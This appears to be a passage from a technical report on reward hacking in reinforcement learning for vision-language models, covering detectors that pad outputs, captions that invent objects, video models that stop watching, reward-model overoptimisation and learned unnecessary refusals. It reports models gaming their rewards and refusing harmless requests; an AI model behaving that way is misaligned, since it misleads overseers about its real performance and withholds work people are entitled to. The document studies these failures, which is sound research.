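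Perception models may not lose variety as steadily as models trained on mathematics. Sun and colleagues found that the entropy of each generated token fluctuated during segmentation training, whereas studies of mathematical reasoning had reported a smooth decline. But average entropy includes every word of the model's written reasoning, so it can stay high even if the model stops using a rare class name. To detect this, a team would have to track how often the name appears among the samples for images that contain the class.

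## Rewards that pay for the wrong output

A reward can score an easy, useless output as highly as a correct one, and training then makes the useless output more common. Researchers have documented this in detection, captioning, object location and video question answering. In most of these cases, the reward was an established evaluation metric that had worked well until someone trained a model on it. The corrections have side effects, and some make a model less likely to report rare objects.

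### A detector that listed every category

In the VLM-R1 experiments, Shen and colleagues gave a vision-language model a list of descriptions and asked for a labelled box around every match. They first rewarded average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and then the stricter mAP, both computed for that one image with the official COCO evaluation program. The program leaves a category out of the average if the ground truth contains no objects in it. This hardly matters on a whole test set, where nearly every category occurs in some image, but on a single image, boxes labelled with absent categories do not affect the score.

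Suppose a street image contains three cars and one wheelchair user, and the model is asked to find cars, wheelchair users, ambulances and pushchairs. If it outputs four correct boxes, its mAP is 1. If it also adds an ambulance and a pushchair that are not there, its mAP is still 1. Naming everything on the list therefore carries no penalty and raises the score whenever a guess is right.

Repeated boxes carried little penalty for a different reason. False boxes that come after the last correct one do not reduce average precision. In the earlier example with four pedestrians, the fifth box repeated the first pedestrian, and the average precision was 0.69 with or without it. Om AI Lab, where most of the team worked, describes in a web article about the experiments how the model used this weakness to raise its score with redundant boxes, especially when the KL penalty was zero.

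The problem showed in the length of the outputs, which grew dramatically during training. When the researchers looked at individual answers, they found the same boxes listed again and again, with a fairly high reward. The COCO test confirmed the damage. Its requests always name all 80 categories, and its score covers the whole test set, so boxes with absent labels count as errors there. The table also shows results from OVDEval, a benchmark with more detailed requests and deliberately misleading labels:

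| Training | COCO (mAP) | OVDEval, overall | OVDEval, celebrities | OVDEval, positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.2 | 25.5 | 13.2 | 47.9 |
| Supervised | 18.5 | 26.5 | 50.4 | 33.7 |
| Reward: average precision at IoU 0.5 | 11.4 | 21.5 | 7.7 | 39.3 |
| Reward: mAP | 11.8 | 21.7 | 10.5 | 39.6 |
| Reward: mAP with a count factor | 21.1 | 31.0 | 55.0 | 42.9 |

Using mAP as the reward lowered mAP on COCO from 14.2 to 11.8. The correction in the last row raised it to 21.1, higher than supervised fine-tuning achieved. Even with the corrected reward, the model handled requests that depend on an object's position worse than before. The paper reports the corrected model's precision as 67.3 in its tables but 57.6 in its text, so mAP is the safer measure of the improvement.

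An experiment log from the same team, *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* (2025), reports a similar result on different training data. After training on COCO with the plain mAP reward, the model scored 23.5, compared with 23.7 before training and 25.5 after supervised fine-tuning. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the evaluation set-up was different. The number of answers with at least 3,000 tokens rose from 281 to 534.

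### The count factor and its cost

Shen and colleagues corrected the reward by multiplying the mAP by

min(1, number of true boxes / number of predicted boxes)

In the street image, the output with the false ambulance and pushchair has six boxes for four objects. Its factor is 4/6, which lowers its reward from 1 to 0.67. An output that lists each of the four correct boxes twice earns 0.5.

The factor also makes the model more cautious about objects it is unsure of. Suppose the model has boxed the three cars perfectly, and some shape in the background is a wheelchair user with probability p. If the shape is a wheelchair user, the image has two categories, and leaving one out halves the mAP. If it isn't, boxing it gives four boxes for three objects.

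| | Wheelchair user is real | No wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|
| Report only the cars | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Add a perfect wheelchair box | 1 | 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 |

Adding the box raises the expected reward when

0.5p > 0.25(1 − p), which means p > 1/3

With the plain mAP reward, any chance above zero was enough to justify adding the box. The required probability rises if the box would be imprecise. A wheelchair box with an IoU of 0.6 counts as a match at only three of the ten COCO thresholds, so its average precision is 0.3. This reduces the possible gain from 0.5 to 0.15, so p must exceed 0.63. If the image also contains one car instead of three, a false box halves the reward, and p must exceed 0.77. A rare object is likely to have a low p and an imprecise box, so the model often does best to leave it out.

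The published results fit this calculation, although they do not include separate figures for rare objects. Shen and colleagues say that the factor makes the model more conservative and that precision improved more than recall at all three model sizes. Recall still rose, by about 10 points in the smallest model but only 1 point in the largest.

Strict requirements had a similar effect on an older detector. In *Active Object Localization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an agent moved a box around the image step by step, then declared that it had found an object. The reward for declaring depended on whether the box's IoU with the object reached 0.6. Performance fell with a higher threshold because the agent learned to declare only clearly visible objects and avoid those partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

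The count factor also leaves a small gap. If the model misses the wheelchair user, it can add one false ambulance without exceeding the true number of boxes, so the ambulance goes unpenalised. Only the mAP penalises returning too few boxes. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) instead subtracts the difference between the predicted and true counts, divided by the number of predicted boxes. With four true boxes, an output with three loses 1/3 and an output with five loses 1/5. The larger penalty for a missing box should encourage a model to report doubtful objects.

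Penalising repetition directly can also hurt performance. In the experiment log, a penalty for repeated elements left precision almost unchanged but lowered recall from 59.1 to 58.0 and mAP from 29.3 to 28.8.

### Recall without precision

Pinto and colleagues first tuned their detector for recall alone. For each image, the reward was the number of real objects that a box matched, minus 0.3 for every duplicate. A box on empty background carried no penalty. If the model assigned a 1% chance that a spot contained a wheelchair user, adding a box there raised the expected reward by up to 0.01.

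Training only for recall raised average recall from 54.4 to 68.4 but lowered mAP from 39.2 to 16.8. Pinto and colleagues had expected mAP to fall, since a model trained this way returns many poor boxes. They kept the recall reward but averaged it over several IoU thresholds, weighted the classes by their frequency and taught the model to predict how good each of its boxes was. These changes produced the mAP of 54.3 described earlier, with recall 1.2 points lower than in the recall-only version.

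The corrected model still returns many more boxes than the supervised one, but it gives the doubtful boxes low confidences, so they rank last and lower mAP only slightly. For rare objects, this may be a better compromise than the count factor in VLM-R1, because a doubtful wheelchair box stays in the output and engineers can set the confidence threshold later. The approach depends on useful confidences, but VLM-R1's evaluation gave every box a confidence of 1.

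### Colours and unfinished captions

Supervised models that add colour to black-and-white photographs tend to produce faded colours, so the same researchers rewarded a model directly for colour saturation. It soon produced extremely saturated images. They changed the reward to the share of pixels above a modest level of colourfulness, beyond which further saturation added nothing. The model could still score well by giving the whole image one dominant colour, so they multiplied the reward by the entropy of the hues, which is highest when the pixels are spread evenly over seven ranges of hue.

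After this correction, the share of vivid pixels rose from 0.46 to 0.97 and the entropy from 1.03 to 1.84. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, its maximum is ln 7 ≈ 1.95, so the trained model uses nearly all the hues about equally. The published examples look lively, but the reward does not compare their colours with the real ones. A photograph of sea and sky, which is almost all blue, would score badly in its true colours.

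For captions, the reward was CIDEr, which compares short word sequences in the model's caption with those in several human captions. The score improved, but Pinto and colleagues read the captions and found that some broke off with the words "with a". Many human captions contain this phrase, so adding it can produce another match even if nothing follows. They report no correction. Treating the end of the sentence as a word in the comparison might fix this, because "with a" followed by the end would match nothing.

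### Invented objects

A caption can also score well while describing something that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows two captions for a photograph of a woman on a mobile phone. The caption that falsely adds that she is sitting on a bench has a CIDEr score of 0.87, while the one that mentions only the woman and the phone scores 0.54. CIDEr counts matching word sequences and does not check whether the objects are in the image.

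"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" introduced CHAIR to measure the problem. CHAIR compares the objects in a caption with those in the image's human captions and object annotations. One version gives the share of captions with at least one invented object, and the other gives the share of mentioned objects that are invented. For the caption with the bench, the second value is 1/3.

They then compared supervised captioning models with versions trained on CIDEr by reinforcement learning:

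| Captioning model | CIDEr, supervised | CIDEr, reward | Captions with an invented object, supervised | Captions with an invented object, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown with object boxes | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr scores of all five models, but invented objects became more common in captions from the three strongest. The supervised TopDown model produced fewer invented objects than the version trained on CIDEr, despite its lower score. The FC model improved on both measures, so the reward does not always have this effect. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) also found better caption scores and more invented objects after training on CIDEr.

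Rohrbach and colleagues also found that the models that invented the most objects tended to make mistakes that a language model would make from the preceding words alone, such as adding a fork to a caption about a plate of food. This matters for unusual scenes. When the test images contained pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training, the supervised TopDown model invented objects in 11.3% of its captions instead of 8.4%.

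A designer could give the model better information instead of changing the reward. The 2021 study added a list of detected object labels to the model's input, which reduced invented objects and also improved the usual caption scores. If the designer instead added CHAIR to the reward, the model could score well by writing very short captions, such as "a street". *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) notes that short answers generally have better CHAIR scores because they contain fewer chances for error. The reward would need a second term for the real objects that the caption mentions. CHAIR also covers only the 80 COCO categories, which do not include wheelchairs, so the model could invent a wheelchair without penalty.

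### Boxes that grow or shrink

Some rewards for a single box depend only on whether the IoU passes a threshold. *GRASP* (2025), a system for aerial and satellite images, gives a reward of 1 if the IoU is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A box that contains the whole object and has just under twice its area has an IoU just above 0.5, so it earns the same reward as a perfect box.

A large box can even be the better choice when the model is unsure of the position. Suppose that a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and the predicted box has the right height and a width of W pixels. As long as W is at most 80, the IoU stays at or above 0.5 if the box is off to the side by no more than

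(40 + W) / 6 pixels

A box of the correct width can therefore be off by up to 13 pixels and still meet the threshold, while a box 76 pixels wide can be off by up to 19. A model whose predicted position is often off by 15 pixels would receive more reward for the oversized box. *GRASP* adds a graded reward based on the distance between the predicted and true boxes, because the threshold alone does not reflect small differences.

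Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, describe models that shrink a box to a single pixel or expand it to cover the whole image in order to raise their scores. They attribute this to Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G1*, who trained a vision-language model to locate buttons and other elements in screenshots. The main experiments there show a milder effect, and they used no IoU threshold:

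| Reward | Box size | Share of boxes centred on the target | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the centre of the box lies inside the target | Fell | Rose | Fell later in training |
| IoU | Rose | Fell | Rose |

The reward for the centre ignores the size of the box, so a single-pixel box at the object's centre would receive the full reward. A box around the whole image would usually receive very little under either reward. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, such a box has an IoU of only 0.004 with a pedestrian of 40 by 100 pixels.

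Plain IoU can favour large boxes even though a perfect box has the highest IoU. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger sampled boxes often overlap the target more. Uncertainty about the position can produce this result. For a target 40 pixels wide, if a box is centred 20 pixels too far to one side, its IoU is 0.33 at the correct width and 0.50 at twice that width.

They noticed the conflict because they tracked all three quantities during training. Combining the two rewards did not reliably solve it, since one could still dominate. They added a third reward that compares each edge of the box with the true edge, and both accuracy and IoU improved. This reward cannot replace the others. It still gives 0.67 when the left and right edges of a box are both wrong by half the width of the image. A model trained on it alone also stopped producing answers in the required format.

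A flawed reward does not always cause measurable harm. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) studied a reward that accepts clicks only inside an annotated box, even when a click elsewhere would have the same effect on the screen. Replacing it with a reward for the actual effect changed average accuracy by less than a quarter of a point on each of four test sets. Individual runs differed by up to about 1.4 points, but the differences reversed when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds. They conclude that the wrongly refused answers acted like noise that averaged out. In the VLM-R1 case, by contrast, the error always favoured the same kind of output, so more training made it worse.

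### Correct answers without watching the video

A reward for the right answer does not depend on how the model found it. According to Wang and colleagues, guessing from language instead of looking at the image is a primary form of reward hacking in systems that combine images and text. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked how this behavior developed as an 8-billion-parameter model learned with GRPO to answer questions about videos. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the required format.

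At intervals, Xu asked the model 640 separate multiple-choice questions about the order of events, first with the normal video and then with its frames shuffled. A model that relies on the order should often change its answer. About 75% of the answers stayed the same at the start, and this share rose to about 91% between steps 16 and 24. A second run with another random seed produced nearly the same curve. Accuracy at this stage was 82%, so neither the reward nor the accuracy score showed this change.

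Xu then subtracted a penalty λ whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video:

| Penalty λ | Same answer after shuffling | Accuracy | Correct, same answer after shuffling | Correct, different answer after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

The last column is the difference between the previous two. The penalty raised the share of correct answers that depended on the order of the frames by 10 to 13 points, but total accuracy fell by 21 to 27 points. Xu argues that much of the lost accuracy had come from guessing rather than understanding.

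The formula suggests another explanation for part of the loss. With λ = 1, a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling receives 1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong answer in the right format receives 0.1. With λ = 2, the correct answer receives −1. If a single frame is enough to answer a question, the model therefore receives more reward for a wrong answer. A penalty smaller than 0.9 would still reward the correct answer more than the wrong one, although it might suppress the shortcut less.

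The timing of the penalty also mattered. When Xu introduced it before the sharp rise, the share of unchanged answers was down to 60% after 50 steps. When he introduced it after the behavior was established, the share stayed between 78% and 88%. These results come from one model and one kind of disturbance. Shuffling also leaves every frame intact, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the frames altogether.

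A similar test for a perception model is to cover the object and run the model again. If it still reports a wheelchair user after someone paints over the wheelchair in the image, it is probably relying on the surroundings, such as a ramp or a hospital entrance.

### Checking the reward before training

Designers can find many of these problems in an afternoon by listing the simplest outputs that might score well and computing their rewards with the planned training code. The table shows the results for the street image with three cars and one wheelchair user. In this example, correct boxes match the ground truth exactly, false boxes come last, and the recall reward uses an IoU threshold of 0.5.

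| Output | mAP on the image | mAP with count factor | Matched objects minus 0.3 per duplicate | Summed IoU minus 0.3 per false box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct boxes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The same, plus a false ambulance and pushchair | 1.00 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Each correct box listed twice | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Four boxes, each containing its object and twice its area | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
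| Three cars only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Three cars and a false ambulance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

If an easy but wrong output earns the same reward as the correct one, the reward needs another term. Plain mAP fails on absent labels and duplicates, and the recall reward fails on absent labels and oversized boxes. The last two rows show that the count factor allows a false box without penalty. For a rare class, designers should also calculate how probable an object must be before reporting it increases the expected reward, as in the wheelchair example.

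They should repeat the exercise on an image that contains none of the requested objects, where the correct output is an empty list. The mAP is undefined for such an image, and the count factor divides zero by zero, so the program needs a special rule. *MedMO* (2026), a model for medical images, gives a neutral reward of 0.5 when an image has no true boxes. If every output receives this value, the GRPO advantages from the box reward are all zero, and that reward does not train the model to avoid false alarms on the image.

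Programming errors can also give wrong outputs a high reward. When two boxes lie apart, the calculated width or height of their overlap is negative, and the code must set negative values to zero before multiplying width by height. Suppose a predicted box is the same size as the 40-by-100-pixel pedestrian but lies beyond its lower right corner, with a gap of 60 pixels in each direction. If the code skips the zeroing step, it computes an overlap of (−60) × (−60) = 3,600 square pixels and a combined area of 8,000 − 3,600 = 4,400. This gives an apparent IoU of 0.82, even though the box touches no part of the pedestrian.

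The list of low-effort outputs depends on the task. For captions, it should include a very short one and one with a plausible invented object. For questions, it should include the most common answer, given without using the image. If the reward has a term for confidence, the list should include a useless box with a confidence of zero. Designers need to test the whole list again after any change to the reward, because a penalty can create a new low-effort output, as the one in Xu's formula does.

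Probably nobody would put a caption ending in "with a" on such a list. Designers can find surprises like this by sampling a few hundred outputs from the starting model, sorting them by reward and reading the highest-scoring ones. They can do the same after a short trial run, when training has begun to shift the model towards high-reward outputs.

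## When further optimisation makes the model worse

Designers can catch an exploit before training if it is easy to think of or common among the starting model's outputs. An exploit that the starting model produces once in a hundred samples may go unnoticed until long training makes it common. Performance on the intended objective can therefore improve at first and then decline, while the reward keeps rising. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

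### A worked example

Suppose a model has three possible outputs for an image of a wheelchair user. The correct output, which has a slightly misplaced box, receives a reward of 0.8. An exploit receives 1.0 because of a flaw in the scoring program, and a miss receives 0.2. The starting model gives these outputs probabilities of 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39, respectively.

Training maximises the mean reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Setting the derivative for each probability to zero, with the probabilities still adding up to 1, gives the optimum:

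new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

At β = 0.2, the three products are 0.60 × e⁴ ≈ 32.8, 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.5 and 0.39 × e¹ ≈ 1.1. They add up to 35.3, so the correct output's new probability is 32.8 / 35.3 ≈ 0.93. A smaller β allows stronger optimisation:

| β | Correct | Exploit | Miss | Mean reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0 |
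| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.77 |
| 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.58 |

At first, optimisation moves probability from the misses, nearly all of it to the correct output, which starts out 60 times as common as the exploit. Once the misses are gone, the reward can rise further only if the exploit replaces the correct output.

As β falls, an output becomes more likely while its reward is above the policy's mean reward, and less likely once the mean exceeds its reward. The correct output has a reward of 0.8, so its probability peaks when the mean reaches 0.8, at a β of about 0.17. The exploit becomes more likely than the correct output when β drops below the difference in their rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities, which is 0.2 / ln 60 ≈ 0.05.

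### Why the decline begins, and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the turning point geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The reward and the intended objective each define a direction in this space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a step in the direction of the reward also improves the intended objective. But frequencies cannot be negative, so the space of possible policies has flat boundaries. When training reaches a boundary, it has to continue along that boundary, and this change of direction may make performance on the intended objective worse.

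In the three-output example, the possible policies form a triangle with a corner for each output. If the intended objective is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the others, the angle between it and the reward is about 74 degrees. Moving the policy straight in the direction of the reward raises the correct share from 0.60 to 0.71, when the share of misses reaches zero. After that, the reward can increase only along the edge from "correct" to "exploit", where the correct share falls to zero. The peak of 0.71 is lower than the 0.93 under the KL penalty because the two methods take different routes through the triangle.

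The same geometry gives a rule for early stopping. Training should stop when

gain in reward / distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible gain

where θ is the largest angle that the designers believe possible between the reward and the intended objective. In the example, the steepest possible gain is 0.59 per unit of distance. With θ at 74 degrees, the threshold is 0.57. The first stretch gains 0.59, so training continues. The second gains only 0.14, so training stops at the corner, before the correct share falls.

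The rule protects the intended objective only if the true angle is no larger than θ. The proof that the rule chooses the best stopping point for the worst case also assumes that the gain per unit of distance shrinks during training. If the gain doesn't shrink, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents the decline. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by comparing the reward with more expensive judgements, such as those from experts. The theory covers a finite number of situations and actions. A detector has so many possible outputs that engineers could only approximate the distances from samples.

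They tested the idea in small artificial environments, such as grids in which an agent walks to a goal. They mixed the true reward with a random one in different proportions, trained on the mixture and measured the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so an imperfect reward often did not cause this decline. The stopping rule prevented the decline every time but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any objective within the angle θ would get worse.

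### The measured curve for learned reward models

Many systems learn the reward from human judgements. People choose the better output in each of many pairs, and a reward model trained on these choices scores new outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far one can optimise against such a model. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of text answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

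The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the curves well:

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b ln d)

best of n samples: gold score = d (a − b d)

The second formula applies to a method that leaves the language model unchanged and picks the sample with the highest reward. The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. According to the formula, the gain falls back to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, whatever the coefficients.

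Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the peak came later and was higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's. The KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

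Gao and colleagues distinguish two sources of the gap between the reward and the gold score. Random errors in the reward make progress slower than it appears. If the error has a quarter of the variance of the gold score and both are normally distributed, only 80% of an increase in reward is real. But these errors alone would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's unreliable scores on outputs unlike any in its training data.

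Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a link between the amount of training data and the divergence it can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√ min(ln(pM), K)

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. pM is thus roughly the number of comparisons that bear on the request. Allowing a divergence well above ln(pM) adds no real gain and risks over-optimisation. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons of text answers, fitted the predicted dependence on M closely.

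The formula suggests that the safe budget is smaller for rare inputs. ln(pM) is 12.6 if all 300,000 comparisons are relevant, but 5.7 if only one in 1,000 is relevant to wheelchair users. This is an extrapolation, because the tests of the theory did not involve images or rare classes.

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in performance and may have made it worse.

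### When a KL penalty is not enough

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write a faulty reward as the true value of an output plus an error. They find that whether a KL penalty can make this reward safe depends on how often the error is extremely large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme errors are much rarer in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution.

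If errors make the reward heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high mean reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true value. For example, suppose the starting model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x². An output with a reward above 10,000 then has a probability of one in 100 million. Raising this to one in 1,000 increases the mean reward by at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.01. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same increase with a divergence of about 0.00015. Almost all outputs stay the same, so the true value hardly changes.

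If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, a KL penalty is enough. If the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper bound, the best policy's true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

Most perception rewards lie between fixed limits, which rules out the catastrophic case. With a reward between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.01 can raise the mean reward by at most about 0.07. An uncapped score from a reward model lacks this protection. A bounded reward can still cause an ordinary decline. In the three-output example, the error is bounded but depends on the true value, because the reward is most inflated for a wrong output.

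Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models for text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for extreme scores found no output worth exploiting, though it covered only a small part of the possible texts. Using the best output found 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the mean reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They think errors in real reward models probably depend on the true value, so their reassuring theorem, which assumes independence, may not apply in practice.

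### Reward hacking in vision-language models

The experiments so far used text or artificial environments. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that receive an image and a request. In the main task, Safety VQA, the model has to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. They combined existing safety datasets, had a large language model rate the risk of each example, and treated examples rated low or medium risk as ambiguous. One set of experiments used only clear cases (649 training and 320 test examples), and the other also included ambiguous cases (906 training and 512 test examples).

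The models were versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each had supervised training first, followed by GRPO with groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.04. The rewards differed in how much they checked:

| Reward | Risky: refuse / answer | Harmless: refuse / answer | Ambiguous: refuse / answer | Additional checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, outcome only | +3 / −3 | −1.5 / +1.5 | +2 / +0.5 | None |
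| R2, answer-aware | +1 / −1.25 | −0.75 / +0.5 | −0.1 / +0.25 | Up to +3 for words shared with a reference answer |
| R3, evidence-aware | As R2 | As R2 | As R2 | As R2, plus a check of visual evidence |

All three also deduct 0.01 per word and penalise repetition. R1 detects refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", regardless of the rest of the text. On a harmless image, an irrelevant six-word answer therefore scores higher than a helpful 60-word one. If the model cannot distinguish risky requests from harmless ones, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the probability that a request is risky exceeds one third. On an ambiguous image, refusing always scores 1.5 points more than answering.

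A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the oracle, the stand-in for human judgement. It received the image, the request, the risk label and a reference answer. Yao and colleagues derived four measures from its verdicts:

- The reward hacking rate is the share of outputs that the oracle classifies as hacking, for instance unnecessary refusals and generic answers.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counted only where the new output has a higher training reward than the supervised model's output.
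- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in quality from the supervised model, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- The worse rate is the share of outputs with a lower quality score than the supervised model's.

Suppose that 40 of 100 new outputs are hacks. The new output has a higher reward than the supervised model's output on 50 of the images, and 25 of those 50 are hacks. The newly rewarded failure rate is then 50%, above the overall rate of 40%, so the increases in reward are concentrated on bad outputs. Yao and colleagues found this pattern on clear inputs with both R1 and R2, in the smallest and the largest model. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures, but the measure alone cannot prove this, because the supervised model's output on the same image may also have been a hack. The quality scores are stronger evidence because they compare the two models directly. With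 R1 on clear inputs, the 2B model's average quality fell by 0.98 points while its reward rose.

### Model size, algorithm and checker

These are the hacking rates in percent:

| Reward and test inputs | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, clear | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| R2, clear | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| R2, with ambiguous cases | 30.6 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 15.8 |
| R3 with keyword check, clear | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

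With ambiguous cases, R1's hacking rate was 48.1% for the 2B model and 39.3% for the 4B model. Larger models hacked less, but even the 32B model gave a worse answer than its supervised version on 54.9% of clear inputs with R1. R2 raised average quality at every size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but 26% to 42% of the answers were worse than before.

A second task, answering questions about charts, produced a similar mismatch. When the reward covered only the format, the reward rose to 4.7 times its initial value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its initial value.

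Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using an extreme reward, which gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for similar wording and −1 for anything else. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, the rate was 67.2% in the 2B model and 45.5% in the 8B model. The researchers recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable. However, GRPO was the slowest to raise the reward in the 2B model, so its lower hacking rate may only reflect less optimisation in the same training time. If one output in a group of eight earns +5 and the others −1, its advantage is 6 in RLOO but about 2.6 in GRPO. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would show whether GRPO is more robust or just slower.

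The keyword version of R3 rewards a response for mentioning objects from a prepared list and penalises words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer. With the average list of 19 objects, mentioning one earns about 0.17 points and mentioning all of them earns 0.75, even if they are irrelevant to the request. Adding this check raised the hacking rate by 2 to 3 percentage points at every model size. With 320 test images, an increase this small could be due to chance for any one model, but the rate rose for all four.

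On the chart task, Yao and colleagues had a model judge whether the answer was grounded in the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that a check's reliability matters more than how much information it contains. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the checker's effect. The two versions ran on different tasks, and the judge was the same model as the oracle, so training may partly have taught the model to satisfy its evaluator.

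Wang and colleagues point out that a reward based on an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots, which the policy can learn to exploit. Suppose that, when shown a wheelchair user, a judge accepts the correct label "wheelchair user" 60% of the time, because it sometimes misses the wheelchair, and accepts the wrong label "pedestrian" 80% of the time. "Pedestrian" then has the higher expected reward, so more training makes the error more common. This can happen even if the judge's average accuracy over all classes is excellent.

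The main limitation of the study is that Qwen models rated the risks, wrote the reference answers and judged the results, and the trained models came from the same family. Any bias these models share would not show up in the scores. The main task was deciding whether to answer, not finding or classifying objects, so the percentages cannot predict how often a detector would exploit its reward.

### Are hard inputs more exposed?

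Yao and colleagues argue that reward hacking is worst near decision boundaries, where the reward and the true objective disagree most. If so, it should be especially severe on hard perception inputs, because their labels and automatic checks are the least reliable. The evidence only partly supports this.

Adding ambiguous cases raised the hacking rate in every published comparison. This is unsurprising for R1, which was designed to favour refusing on ambiguous images, whereas the reference answers complied with the request. R2 is a better test because it slightly favours answering, and its rates still rose by 3 to 5 points. These averages may understate the effect, because only 182 of the 512 test examples were ambiguous. If the 2B model's rate on the other 330 stayed at 25.5%, its rate on the ambiguous ones would have been about 40%. But the model had also trained on different data, so its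 rate on the clear examples may have changed. The oracle is probably less reliable on ambiguous images, so some of the extra "hacks" may be disputable.

To support their explanation, Yao and colleagues write that Heckel and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning focuses on ambiguous prompts, "which are also the most vulnerable to reward hacking". The cited paper, *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026), does not support this argument. In it, a prompt is ambiguous if the current model solves it some of the time, whether or not its label is clear. GRPO does learn most from such prompts, but it learns little from very hard ones, which partly protects those from a faulty reward. The paper studies mathematical tasks with checkable answers and does not measure reward hacking.

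Heckel and colleagues propose giving hard prompts more weight. In a number puzzle that the starting model solved only 2.5% of the time, this raised final accuracy from about 74% to 80%. It made no notable difference for models that were already fairly good. One of their methods gives every wrong answer an advantage of −1, even when every answer in the group is wrong. This would be risky with unreliable labels, because a wrong label could make the method penalise the right answer in every sample.

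Hard inputs can be more exposed even when their labels are as reliable as any others. In the three-output example, suppose that the correct output starts at 0.02 instead of 0.60 and the miss at 0.97, with the same rewards and the same exploit:

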